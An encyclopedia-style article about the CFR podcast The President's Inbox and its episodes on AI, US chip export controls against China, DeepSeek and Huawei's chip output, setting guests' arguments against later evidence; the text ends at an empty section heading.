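# The President's Inbox on Artificial Intelligence and U.S.–China Technology Competition

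## The podcast and its episodes on AI and technology

*The President's Inbox* is a weekly podcast on American foreign policy from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a research and membership organisation based in New York. James M. Lindsay, a senior fellow there, interviews one or two guests for about 35 minutes on a problem facing the US president. Since 2018 those problems have included artificial intelligence (AI), the advanced chips that AI runs on, and the technology rivalry between the United States and China. The guests disagree about whether Washington gains by keeping its best chips out of China, and whether the two countries are in an AI race at all. CFR takes no institutional positions, so the opinions on the programme are those of the host and guests.

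### From transition series to weekly interview

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) announced *The President's Inbox* as a Thursday show on the challenges awaiting the next president, hosted by Lindsay and Robert McMahon with a rotating panel of CFR experts. The earliest entry in *The President's Inbox Episodes by Topic* (2021), a CFR index updated until 2024, is dated 11 November 2016, three days after Donald Trump first won the presidency. By late January 2017, eleven more transition episodes had followed, on subjects from trade to Brexit. None had AI in its title. The episode of 15 December 2016 covered cybersecurity, and one of its two guests was Adam Segal, who returned in 2025 to explain the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

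Lindsay now hosts alone. In *The President's Inbox Episodes by Topic (2024-2026)*, he counts almost five hundred episodes since the debut, which fits a weekly schedule over nearly ten years. In November 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' feed for the show listed only 367 episodes, along with 5.8 million downloads, presumably because the feed no longer holds every episode.

Lindsay is a generalist who stops guests when they use jargon. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek Upends AI Competition, With Adam Segal*, from February 2025, Lindsay asked Segal to explain "larger ecosystem" and, later, "artificial general intelligence". In the Council's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, from mid-2026, Lindsay interrupted to ask "What is AGI?" and checked that "the Valley" meant Silicon Valley and not the San Fernando Valley. These questions make the transcripts more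 useful, though they can sound pedantic, because two guests who use the same word have each had to define it.

Lindsay also presents the opposing case, usually as something people are saying, and asks the guest to judge it. He gave Segal two opposing interpretations of DeepSeek's success. One was that Washington had restricted chip sales to China without enforcing the restrictions, and should now enforce them. Under the other interpretation, the restrictions were futile because they pushed China to develop its own technology. Ten months later, Lindsay interviewed Jonathan Hillman, who had directed a CFR task force on economic security. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, Lindsay opened by remarking that much of the debate was about slowing Chinese innovation, and asked for equal attention to promoting American innovation.

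Lindsay presses some guests harder than others, and he questioned Graylin more gently than Segal. He supplied part of Graylin's argument, that withholding technology could prove counterproductive, and did not question a striking comparison of American and Chinese AI spending. Nobody else has a chance to object in this format. For the 2024 election, Lindsay sometimes booked two guests who could be expected to disagree, such as Liza Tobin of the Special Competitive Studies Project and Jake Werner of the Quincy Institute on China, but he did not do this for any episode devoted to AI. The only AI episode with two guests, on Silicon Valley and warfare, featured co-authors. Disagreements over AI therefore appear across separate episodes, often months or years apart, and guests seldom answer one another by name.

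CFR produced the Graylin transcript with AI and warns that it may contain errors. For example, the transcript refers to a "fabled model" from the AI company Anthropic, where Graylin evidently meant its model Claude Fable.

### The AI and technology episodes

At least fourteen episodes up to late November 2026 are mainly about AI, chips or new military technology. Four more, marked below with an asterisk, are mainly about a summit or an election but include a question about AI.

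| Date | Guest | Subject or question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2018 | Paul Scharre, Center for a New American Security | "Killer robots" and autonomous weapons |
| 19 February 2019 | Samm Sacks, New America | How is AI developing in the United States and in China? |
| 6 December 2022 | Sebastian Mallaby, CFR | What will follow from the US ban on selling advanced chips to China? |
| 28 March 2023 | Paul Scharre, Center for a New American Security | How does AI change competition between the great powers? |
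| 12 September 2023 | Jessica Brandt, Brookings Institution | How might AI affect the 2024 US elections? |
| 13 February 2024 | Kat Duffy, CFR | The governance of AI |
| 14 May 2024 | Andrew Reddie, University of California, Berkeley | The impact of AI on warfare |
| 6 August 2024 | Christopher Kirchhoff, and Raj Shah of Shield Capital | Silicon Valley and the future of warfare |
| 4 February 2025 | Adam Segal, CFR | What does DeepSeek's new model mean for the American lead and for US policy? |
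| 5 November 2025 | Michael Horowitz, University of Pennsylvania and CFR | How are new weapons changing the battlefield, and is the Pentagon adapting? |
| 12 November 2025 | Jessica Brandt, CFR | What does AI do to cyber operations, influence campaigns and intelligence gathering? |
| 19 November 2025 | Chris McGuire, CFR | Will denying China chips preserve the American lead or speed up Chinese innovation? |
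| 3 December 2025 | Jonathan Hillman, CFR | How can Washington protect critical technologies without stifling growth? |
| 13 May 2026* | Rush Doshi, CFR | The Trump–Xi summit in Beijing: will the two sides negotiate on AI? |
| 20 May 2026* | Nicholas Burns, Harvard University | After the summit: how much could a dialogue on AI matter? |
| June or July 2026 | Alvin Wang Graylin, Asia Society and Stanford University | Does it make sense to think of AI as a race? |
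| 23 September 2026* | Julian Gewirtz, Columbia University, and Bonny Lin, Center for Strategic and International Studies | Xi Jinping's visit to Washington: what can an AI dialogue deliver? |
| 7 October 2026* | Jessica Brandt, CFR | Foreign meddling in the midterms: will AI make it worse? |

Lindsay's index lists Kirchhoff's fellow guest as "Raj M. Singh", apparently a mistake for Raj M. Shah, who wrote the book *Unit X* with Kirchhoff. CFR gives no date for the Graylin episode, but in it Lindsay refers to the Beijing summit of May 2026 as past, and Graylin looks ahead to European rules due that August.

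CFR fellows were the guests on seven of the fourteen main episodes. Some guests helped make the policies they discuss. Segal advised the State Department's cyber bureau in 2023 and 2024, and Brandt ran the US intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center before joining CFR. Four of the fourteen episodes belong to "Are We Ready?", a series of nine interviews between October and December 2025. Lindsay asked Washington insiders in the series whether the country is prepared for a more dangerous world, according to the show notes of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The President’s Inbox*.

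The fourteen episodes make up about 3 per cent of the almost five hundred, and the share stays below 4 per cent if the four with an asterisk are included. On the feed's lower count, the range would be 4 to 5 per cent. CFR's subject headings are a poor guide to these episodes. Its older index lists twelve episodes under "Cybersecurity and Technology", only four of them about AI, and files Mallaby's episode on the chip ban under China and Reddie's on AI in warfare under defence policy.

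AI episodes also come in bursts. There were five in the programme's first seven years, three in 2024, five in 2025 (four of them within a month) and, as far as the listings show, one in 2026. The weekly programme follows the news, which in 2026 was largely about war. Of the ten episodes that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) released from 28 January to 1 April 2026, four dealt with the war in Iran and none with AI. None of the twelve episodes from 2 September to late November, the last of which is in the Apple listing, was devoted to AI either, though the subject came up repeatedly in passing. In one, Will Hurd, a former congressman, discussed whether Congress can recover its oversight role in an age of AI. By then CFR had another outlet for such topics, *The Interconnect*, a podcast on emerging technology that it introduced in February 2025 and makes with the Stanford Emerging Technology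 Review.

The programme's advertising, by contrast, gave AI more prominence. In January 2026 the home page of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The President's Inbox* opened with "A rising China. War in Europe. A warming planet." By 13 March, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Podcasts*, the third item had become "The AI race." The change fell in or near a stretch with no AI episodes, so it is better evidence of how CFR wished to present the show than of what the show had been airing. CFR had used the phrase before, in the title of the 2019 Sacks interview, *The Global Artificial Intelligence Race With Samm Sacks*. Lindsay, who distrusts the phrase, asked Segal whether anyone could meaningfully talk of winning such a race, and told Graylin, "I'm not sure you can really say that somebody won the electricity race."

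### Terms that recur

*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It depends on the number and quality of their chips. Most of these are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and the leading designer is the American company Nvidia. Compute matters to governments partly because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, whereas an algorithm can spread through a research paper. But a company can also rent chips in another country through the cloud, in which case no chips cross the border.

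Electricity is the usual example of a *general-purpose technology*, one that changes most of the economy as firms and households adopt it. Segal, drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, pointed out that electricity changed war through its use in everything, not through electric ray guns. If AI is similar, adoption by firms, government and the armed forces may matter more than owning the best model at a given moment.

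*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though the podcast's guests described it differently. Segal emphasized breadth, contrasting AGI with older systems that could answer questions about placing an advertisement but could not work out how a protein folds. Graylin described a system as smart as the average person, which could replace people in white-collar jobs. The term matters in Washington because some people expect an AGI to improve its own design faster than human programmers could, until it becomes a superintelligence far beyond any rival and gives whoever built it first a lasting lead. If that did not happen, it would be hard to say what would count as winning the competition.

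An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers it acquires in training, so that anyone can download, run and adapt it. Lindsay and the guests generally say "open source", which is looser, since a developer can publish the parameters and keep the training data secret. Graylin said that outsiders have published about 200,000 variants of Qwen, the open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *distillation*, a related practice, a developer puts questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, suspected DeepSeek of doing this.

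### The chip controls in order of date

Chip controls are the US export rules that keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, from China. They started with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics group. In May 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. A year later the department extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools, so Huawei lost its main chip manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan.

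In October 2022 the Biden administration extended its restrictions from one company to all of China. The new rules barred sales to China of chips that exceeded set levels of processing power and data-transfer speed between chips. They also restricted chipmaking equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations released Mallaby's interview, the programme's first on the subject, two months later. Nvidia meanwhile designed the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower connections, to stay within the limit. In October 2023 the administration rewrote the criteria to cover them, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less processing power but fast memory. Segal regarded this back and forth as ordinary policymaking, in which officials seldom get the technical details right the first time.

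The Biden administration added high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to the controls in December 2024. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it issued a much broader rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. Three weeks later, Segal described a set of executive orders meant to control the diffusion of the technology, with cloud access a particular worry. But the central measure was a Commerce Department regulation, which the second Trump administration withdrew in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

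The new administration reversed its policy on the H20 within months. In April 2025 it required a licence, which in practice stopped sales, and in July it said it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip several times as powerful as the H20, to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the United States. The offer excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against H200 licences with case-by-case review. According to Graylin, China had turned the offer down by the middle of the year.

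The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China Chip War, With Chris McGuire* came out nineteen days before Trump's H200 announcement, and the Graylin interview came out about half a year after the announcement, so the two men were not judging quite the same policy.

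## The case for keeping advanced chips from China

The guests who support chip controls list what a country needs to be strong in AI, identify the item that China can get only from the United States and its allies, and propose withholding it. Paul Scharre made this argument in March 2023 and Chris McGuire in November 2025. Both chose hardware, but Scharre still counted talent as a great American strength and McGuire did not, so by 2025 nearly the whole case depended on chips and the machines that make them.

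### Scharre's four sources of AI power

Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, was then director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, he compared AI with industrialisation. Britain and Germany industrialised early and gained economic and then military power, while Russia had fallen far behind them by the end of the nineteenth century. To avoid falling behind as Russia did, he argued, a country needs data, compute, talent and institutions. Machine learning also needs algorithms, but Scharre left them off the list because they are too difficult to control.

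Lindsay had heard for years that China was bound to win on data, since it has more people and a government unconcerned about privacy. Scharre thought the right measure was how many users a company has, and Facebook and YouTube each had more than 2 billion around the world, against 1.2 billion for WeChat. Data also transfers badly from one task to another. A large collection of Chinese faces does little to help an AI recognize other faces and nothing to help one fly a fighter jet.

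He used "institutions" to mean the organisations that put the technology to use. Americans invented the aeroplane, but this gave the United States no meaningful advantage by the Second World War, when all the great powers had aircraft and what mattered was who used them best.

He thought the United States had large advantages in talent and compute. More than half of China's top computer science undergraduates went to the United States for graduate school, he said, and 90 per cent of those who took a doctorate there stayed. China imported over $400 billion of chips a year. Neither country made the most advanced chips, about 90 per cent of which came from Taiwan, where the factories depended on American technology.

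Lindsay asked whether Chinese buyers could get chips through front companies, or eventually learn to make their own. Scharre replied that the manufacturing equipment mattered most. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands controlled 90 per cent of the world market for it, and the Dutch company ASML had a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits. He said China would struggle to catch up if the three governments kept cooperating. He called the Biden administration's restrictions on equipment a good move, but had "some concerns", which he did not specify, about the restrictions on chips themselves. One practical reason to prefer equipment controls is that they are harder to evade. Smugglers can hide chips and Chinese companies can rent them abroad, but a lithography machine is enormous and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running.

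### McGuire's narrower case

McGuire worked on technology at the National Security Council before joining the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). According to the CFR transcript, he divided AI into hardware, algorithms, data, talent and applications, and said hardware was the only area where either side had a big edge. He said China had four times as many people as the United States, and engineers any American laboratory would hire. It had at least as much data, because its developers can use data from both inside and outside the national internet firewall. Its companies were also quicker to turn a model into a product. A month later, in CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), McGuire added electricity generation to the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States.

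This is a considerable retreat from Scharre's account in 2023, which named hardware and talent as the two important areas where America had a huge advantage. Part of the change arises because Scharre looked at where the best researchers choose to work, while McGuire looked mostly at how many engineers there are. McGuire also said that American universities probably still attract the very best, and that the top 1 per cent of papers often matter more than all the rest. Neither guest showed that the flow of Chinese graduates to the United States had reversed. On data, Scharre was thinking largely of what companies collect from their users. His figures for Facebook and WeChat would matter less to language models, which learn mainly from text, much of which developers in both countries can gather.

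McGuire argued that hardware matters because models need compute both for training and for inference, when they answer questions. More training compute generally produces a more capable model, and a model that can compute for longer at inference tends to answer better. A country short of chips will therefore have trouble both building good models and running them for many users. Lindsay asked whether someone might find a way to manage with less compute. McGuire accepted that this was possible but saw good reasons to doubt it.

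He also argued that China would find chipmaking machines harder to copy than anything else. Chinese firms have caught up in electric vehicles and hold about 90 per cent of the drone market. McGuire warned against underestimating them, but saw no contradiction in expecting China to master everything else and fail at this. Chinese firms had not managed to reverse-engineer the machines, which he said have 20,000 parts from supply chains around the world. Five companies, three of them American, make most of the advanced equipment. Nuclear weapons spread partly because the technology has changed little since the 1940s, whereas advanced chips are more complicated to make. In his view, China has all the money and energy it needs but cannot proceed without the machines.

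The same dependence lets Washington control chips that never enter the United States. Ordinary export controls cover only goods leaving the country, but the foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology. TSMC cannot make advanced chips in Taiwan without such technology, so it needs Washington's permission to supply Huawei, even with chips that Huawei designed. Huawei lost access to TSMC this way in 2020, and the Biden administration's countrywide controls took the same approach.

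The rule is less useful when allies object, and they had reason to object. McGuire said chipmaking equipment was the European Union's largest export to China in 2024 and Japan's second largest. Lindsay said Japanese and Dutch diplomats would have liked much more consultation, much earlier. McGuire replied that there had been a lot of consultation, and that equipment makers were doing well anyway because so many countries were building chip factories.

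### What a lead is worth

Lindsay then asked why it should matter that an American system scores higher if a Chinese system is good enough to find American submarines or break into American networks. McGuire answered that AI systems will sometimes fight each other directly. When one system attacks a network and another defends it, the better one "might just dominate" the engagement, and the same could be true of autonomous weapons. His answer doesn't address the submarine example, where the main obstacles are the ocean and the submarine's design rather than an opposing AI system, so a second-best model may do the job well enough.

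McGuire immediately qualified the claim. A lead counts only once the armed forces are using the better technology, and the Pentagon is not good at buying technology quickly. If American models are a year ahead, but the Pentagon takes a year to build them into its systems and the Chinese military adopts its own models almost at once, both sides field equally good AI on the same day. In McGuire's words, "then it's a tie". He stressed that the numbers were hypothetical, but in general the military lead is the lead in models minus the extra time the Pentagon takes to adopt them. Chip controls can lengthen the lead in models, and they may slow Chinese adoption too, because running models takes chips, but they can't speed up adoption at the Pentagon.

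For this reason McGuire wanted the strategy to have a second half, which he called "running faster". He wanted the government to speed up permits for data centres, get more energy into the grid and give American firms as many chips as possible. Lindsay pointed out that voters already blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and that states, counties and towns all have a say in new power lines. McGuire suggested private power stations that serve only data centres, and more building in allied countries such as Canada, which has hydroelectric power. He also wanted immigration reform that would let very talented people stay, including the best from China. He said members of both parties agree with this in private, but the politics get in the way whenever there is actual legislation.

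Two weeks later, Lindsay devoted an episode to the domestic side of the problem. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Economic Security Challenge, With Jonathan Hillman*, Hillman said his CFR task force had found no shortage of private investment in American AI, but a weakness in its supplies. Data centres need the boards that chips sit on, optical networking gear and power equipment, and chip factories need special gases and chemicals. American firms buy too much of this abroad, some of it from China. The task force also identified about a dozen minerals important for AI, quantum computing or biotechnology for which the United States gets at least 65 per cent of its supply from one source, usually China.

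Hillman favoured producing somewhat more in the United States and the rest among trusted partners, such as Japan for chemicals and gases. He proposed an economic security centre in the Commerce Department, because the government's powers are scattered across agencies, and companies are reluctant to share what they know about their suppliers. He thought officials should first ask whether the market has failed. If they step in, he would have several firms compete to meet a goal, so that one firm's failure does less political damage. Lindsay had brought up Solyndra, the solar panel company whose collapse President Obama's critics used against him for years.

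McGuire described a supply chain in which China depends on American tools, but Hillman noted that the same industry also depends on China, which had already used its hold on rare earths as a weapon. This dependence complicates McGuire's case more than either guest acknowledged. Each time Washington tightens the chip controls, it has to allow for similar retaliation, and few of Hillman's remedies would be ready quickly.

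### DeepSeek as a test

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model that competed with the best American ones. Investors had assumed that such a model required vast spending and Nvidia's most powerful chips, and Nvidia briefly lost about $600 billion in market value. If a Chinese firm could match American laboratories cheaply and with inferior chips, there was little point in keeping advanced chips from China.

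Segal examined these assumptions in February 2025. Reports had put the cost of training at $6 million. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, he said this covered only the last stage of training, and that the company had invested more than $1.3 billion in the whole programme, or "three hundred times more". In fact, $1.3 billion is a little over two hundred times $6 million, and he was comparing one training run with the company's entire investment in the programme. Both figures could be right, and Segal was too hasty in calling the smaller one probably untrue, but it was a mistake to read $6 million as the cost of entering the competition.

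Segal also cited analysts who thought DeepSeek probably had 50,000 Nvidia processors, many more than people had supposed. He did not say how the company got them. Some could have been the weaker versions that Nvidia designed to stay within the limits. If the estimate is right, DeepSeek relied on American chips, and the controls did not stop it from getting them. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of distillation, a practice Segal described as common in the field. If OpenAI was right, DeepSeek had drawn on an American model as well. Even so, Segal credited the company with a real advance in algorithms and architecture that reduced the number of chips it needed.

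Segal relied most on a complaint from DeepSeek's head, who said that chips had been the company's biggest constraint and that it would want more. Segal concluded that the controls were having an effect, though it was too early to judge them fully. He also accepted part of the opposing argument. Chinese professors used to look down on work with private companies, but the controls had put them under heavy pressure to help, and state laboratories were forming similar ties. In the long run, these ties would make China more innovative, which Washington did not want. DeepSeek's staff had also trained in China rather than returning from American companies or universities, an early sign that the American talent advantage Scharre described was weakening.

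Events since then fit both parts of Segal's judgement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. McGuire noted that DeepSeek again named compute as its main constraint in December 2025. In April 2026, according to the South China Morning Post, DeepSeek announced a shift to Huawei's chips. The AI Central newsletter reports that one of these chips supports inference for the DeepSeek V4 model, which is easier than training it.

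### Chinese chips in 2026

In a December 2025 article, McGuire forecast Huawei's output in a middle case and a high case, which he called very aggressive. The forecasts were precise enough to check, and Epoch AI estimated the actual figures in September 2026.

| | McGuire's middle case | McGuire's high case | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
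| Huawei AI chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Huawei's output of computing power as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | under 3% | 4–5% | under 4% |

So McGuire's middle case underestimated the number of chips, by half for 2025, but was roughly right about their combined computing power. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is rated at about a seventh of the computing power. Other estimates of Huawei's output are lower. David Feith, who supports the controls, cites a figure of 1 to 2 per cent of American output in an article for the Hudson Institute. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts the share below 1 per cent, counting only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips.

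On quality, McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times by late 2027, and Epoch AI estimates about 17.5 times for that year. Both calculations start from the two companies' published plans, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would be. Somala and Bye (2026) report in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei has since sped up its plans, but they still expect it to stay about four years behind until 2030. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei tries to compensate for its weaker chips by wiring thousands of them into one system. Epoch AI thinks this could narrow the gap in practice, but has not seen enough results to tell by how much.

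The best evidence that the controls explain the gap comes from Huawei's chips. A teardown showed that its leading chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, some of the foreign parts that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. For its 2026 chip, Huawei relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and has made the processors about 40 per cent smaller. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because SMIC's less mature process spoils too many large processors. McGuire had suspected as much from the published specifications.

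For now, though, the tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. McGuire did not mention it in the interview. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million units before Washington restricted it, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory production is growing fast, but even on optimistic assumptions Huawei's output in 2030 would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

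McGuire's claim about the machines has held up less well. China can evidently copy the older ones, though slowly, but has not yet shown that it can copy the newest. In July 2026, Li reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026) that China had begun producing immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, the generation before EUV. With repeated exposures, these machines can print the 7-nanometre-class circuits that SMIC uses for AI chips. A ChinaTechNews article, *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), contrasted the news with a forecast made only a month earlier that China would not make the machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. That forecast could still prove right. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) gives a Chinese target of five DUV machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML, and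 reports that China's EUV prototype had produced no chips. In October, Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, still judged China to be far behind.

McGuire also misjudged Beijing, at least so far. He wrote that its refusal of Nvidia's H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips, and warned that 3 million of the more powerful H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce on its own in any year before 2028 or 2029. Washington offered the H200, and Beijing kept it out as well. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed requests to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, of which the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. But the records list those licences as "Approved, not shipped", according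 to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Huawei has gained from Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's chips. Its chairman says its chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

These production figures don't measure how much compute Chinese companies have. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of it. One supplier was Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Investigators also suspect it of smuggling. When Lindsay raised the issue of front companies in 2023, Scharre responded by talking about chipmaking equipment. The evidence as of 2026 suggests he was right to prioritize equipment,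 since those controls still keep China's factories well behind TSMC's, while a great many Nvidia chips have got past the controls on chips.

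## Doubts about chip controls and about an AI race

Two months into the chip controls, Sebastian Mallaby raised the main objection to them. He feared that an embargo would force China to build its own chip industry, leaving Washington with nothing to withhold. In 2026 Alvin Wang Graylin argued that this was already happening, and that China was not competing in the AI race Washington hoped to win.

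### Mallaby's warning

Sebastian Mallaby, who writes on international economics at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), described the October 2022 rules as a four-level embargo in CFR's *The U.S.-China Economic Cold War, With Sebastian Mallaby*. The first level covered advanced chips, including those that foreign factories make with American technology. The second covered the machines that make chips. American firms had to stop selling these to China, while the Dutch company ASML could continue for the moment, though it was under heavy pressure from Washington. The third covered the equipment and software used to make those machines. The fourth required American citizens and, he thought, green card holders to stop helping Chinese chip factories.

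Lindsay asked whether the chip controls were a declaration of economic warfare. Mallaby thought they were, despite President Biden's assurances that there need be no new Cold War. He compared China with the European countries that had relied on Russian gas because it was cheap, although they knew the risk. China had been trying to build a chip industry since about 2000, but imports were convenient. Now that Washington had cut them off, he said, China would do "anything and everything" to replace them. He thought this might take two or three years, with know-how from South Korea, Taiwan, Japan or the Netherlands.

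One of Mallaby's two precedents was SEMATECH, an industry consortium that Washington backed in the 1980s, when Japanese chipmakers were ahead, to reduce the share of faulty chips from American factories. After six or seven years the share had fallen, but Japan had improved too and the gap was the same. Mallaby still thought it complacent to bet against China, which he guessed would bring five times the determination and twenty-five times the money. But the precedent supports the controls at least as well as it supports his warning, because American chipmakers improved for years without gaining on Japan's, much as Huawei has improved without gaining on Nvidia.

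The other precedent was a ban on satellite exports. In the 1990s American companies built satellites and China launched them, and Mallaby said the United States had 73 per cent of the export market. After some of the rockets blew up, engineers from both countries investigated together, and senators realised how much American know-how was reaching China. Congress put commercial satellites back under the State Department's rules for arms exports through the defence authorisation act for 1999, which was named after Senator Strom Thurmond, though Mallaby recalled it as the "Helms Act". China turned to satellite makers elsewhere, and they improved by serving a busy customer.

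The satellite ban is an imperfect precedent for chip controls. European companies learned to build satellites without American parts, but nobody has yet made advanced chips without American tools. Mallaby also said that China led in launching satellites until SpaceX came along, but China had supplied the rockets from the start, so the ban had not withheld them.

Mallaby's three-year timetable ran out in December 2025. Huawei still relied on foreign processors and memory, and China did not start producing immersion DUV machines until the following July. Mallaby was also wrong about the allies. He doubted that they would join the controls, or stay, unless Washington offered them better access to the American market, and he wanted it to return to the kind of trade deals that had bound the West together in the late 1940s. Washington made no such offer, yet in March 2023 Scharre told Lindsay that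 Japan and the Netherlands were joining, according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript. The growth in Huawei's output supports Mallaby's point about incentives, which has held up better than his timetable.

### Mallaby and McGuire in 2026

In 2022, Mallaby thought China's ambitions, combined with its threats to Taiwan, required some response, and he wrote a long essay in the *Washington Post* supporting the controls. In early 2026 he invited McGuire onto *The Spillover*, a CFR podcast on economics and technology that he co-hosts, and said he had begun to doubt the policy. Their exchange, in the episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, is the closest CFR's podcasts come to the debate that *The President's Inbox* never held.

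Mallaby first doubted that anyone could enforce the controls. McGuire acknowledged the smuggling and added that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on the clouds of Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The Trump administration had put nothing in place of the Biden-era restrictions on such use. When Mallaby asked whether this loophole was a bigger problem than enforcement, McGuire said that at this point it was. Washington could arguably switch off cloud accounts in an emergency, but Mallaby wondered how it would know which ones were Chinese.

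Mallaby also questioned what the controls were supposed to buy. The head of a leading American AI company had told him two or three years earlier that slowing China by three or four years would be enough. By then American models would be improving themselves and the contest would be over. Mallaby had come to find this far too simple. A law firm that wants to use AI on its clients' data has to get their consent, protect the data from hackers and sign complicated agreements, however clever the model is. (His remaining objection, that the controls cost Washington China's help against terrorists and rogue states, belongs with the debate on rules for AI.)

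McGuire replied that the Biden White House had never based the policy on an intelligence explosion. Some officials were certain that models would keep improving with more compute, and others, including McGuire, thought it a strong possibility, but all of them expected the controls to be worthwhile either way. He and Mallaby agreed that faster adoption could offset a lead of three to six months. McGuire thought nothing could offset a lead of 18 to 24 months, and he expected the controls to hurt China more as each generation of models needed more chips. By 2027 or 2028, he said, China might not have enough compute to train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

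### Algorithms against scale

Graylin, who has worked in technology for about 35 years, some 20 of them in China, disputes the assumption behind that forecast. He told Lindsay that Washington puts far too much weight on the number of chips. By his rule of thumb, ten times as much compute halves a model's error rate, so a hundred times as much would only cut it to a quarter. The largest data centres already hold hundreds of thousands of chips, and another tenfold increase is close to impossible, but changing one line of code might bring a five- or tenfold gain. He also mentioned better training data, new ways of handling memory, and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on less hardware.

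McGuire concedes part of this. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, he told Mallaby that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability, and he worried that a small open model on a home computer could one day do serious harm.

Suppose a frontier model takes 10^26 operations to train. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 is rated at about 780 trillion operations a second, so 50,000 of them running at a third of that speed could train the model in about three months. China made many times that number of chips in 2025, so a shortage of chips would not stop a determined Chinese company from training such a model. McGuire's forecast holds only if frontier models come to need far more than 10^26 operations.

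But better algorithms depend on chips too, because researchers find them by running experiments. Gains from algorithms also multiply gains from scale, though Graylin tended to treat the two as alternatives. If a technique makes training five times as efficient for everyone, a company with a million chips still has ten times the effective computing power of one with a hundred thousand. Since good techniques leak and chips are harder to copy, progress in algorithms could leave the American advantage in hardware largely intact.

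Graylin said that the United States spends over $1 trillion a year on AI and China $50–80 billion, yet Chinese models come within 2 or 3 per cent on the benchmarks. He gave no source for these figures, but the spending ratio, between 12 and 20 to 1, is of the same order as an estimate of the gap in compute by Jordan Schneider, who runs the *ChinaTalk* newsletter. Schneider said in *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a July 2026 episode of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Spillover*, that the rest of the world has 10 to 12 times as much compute as China.

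The benchmark gap is harder to measure. Around the time of the Beijing summit in May, Mallaby said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump-Xi + Mutually Assured Disruption + Boeing, Beef, and Beans* that a US government analysis put DeepSeek's latest model eight months behind the American frontier. In July, Schneider put the best Chinese models five or six months behind. Neither estimate contradicts Graylin, because two models can be months apart and still score within a few points of each other on a test that is fairly easy for both. Measuring the gap in months is more useful for judging whether a lead will last as long as it takes to adopt a model.

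The larger fault in the comparison is that American companies are spending most of the trillion dollars on capacity to serve models to customers, not on beating China at benchmarks. Schneider pointed out that serving a model takes far more compute than training it, and by his numbers China has little capacity to do so.

Graylin's worry about whether that capacity will be profitable is better founded. He said the cost of a gigawatt of data centres had risen from $10–12 billion to $45–50 billion in two or three years, while the price of a given quality of answer was falling steeply every year, and he called this a recipe for economic disaster. There need not be a disaster if customers buy enough additional answers to make up for the lower price, but investors are depending on that.

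### What the controls taught China

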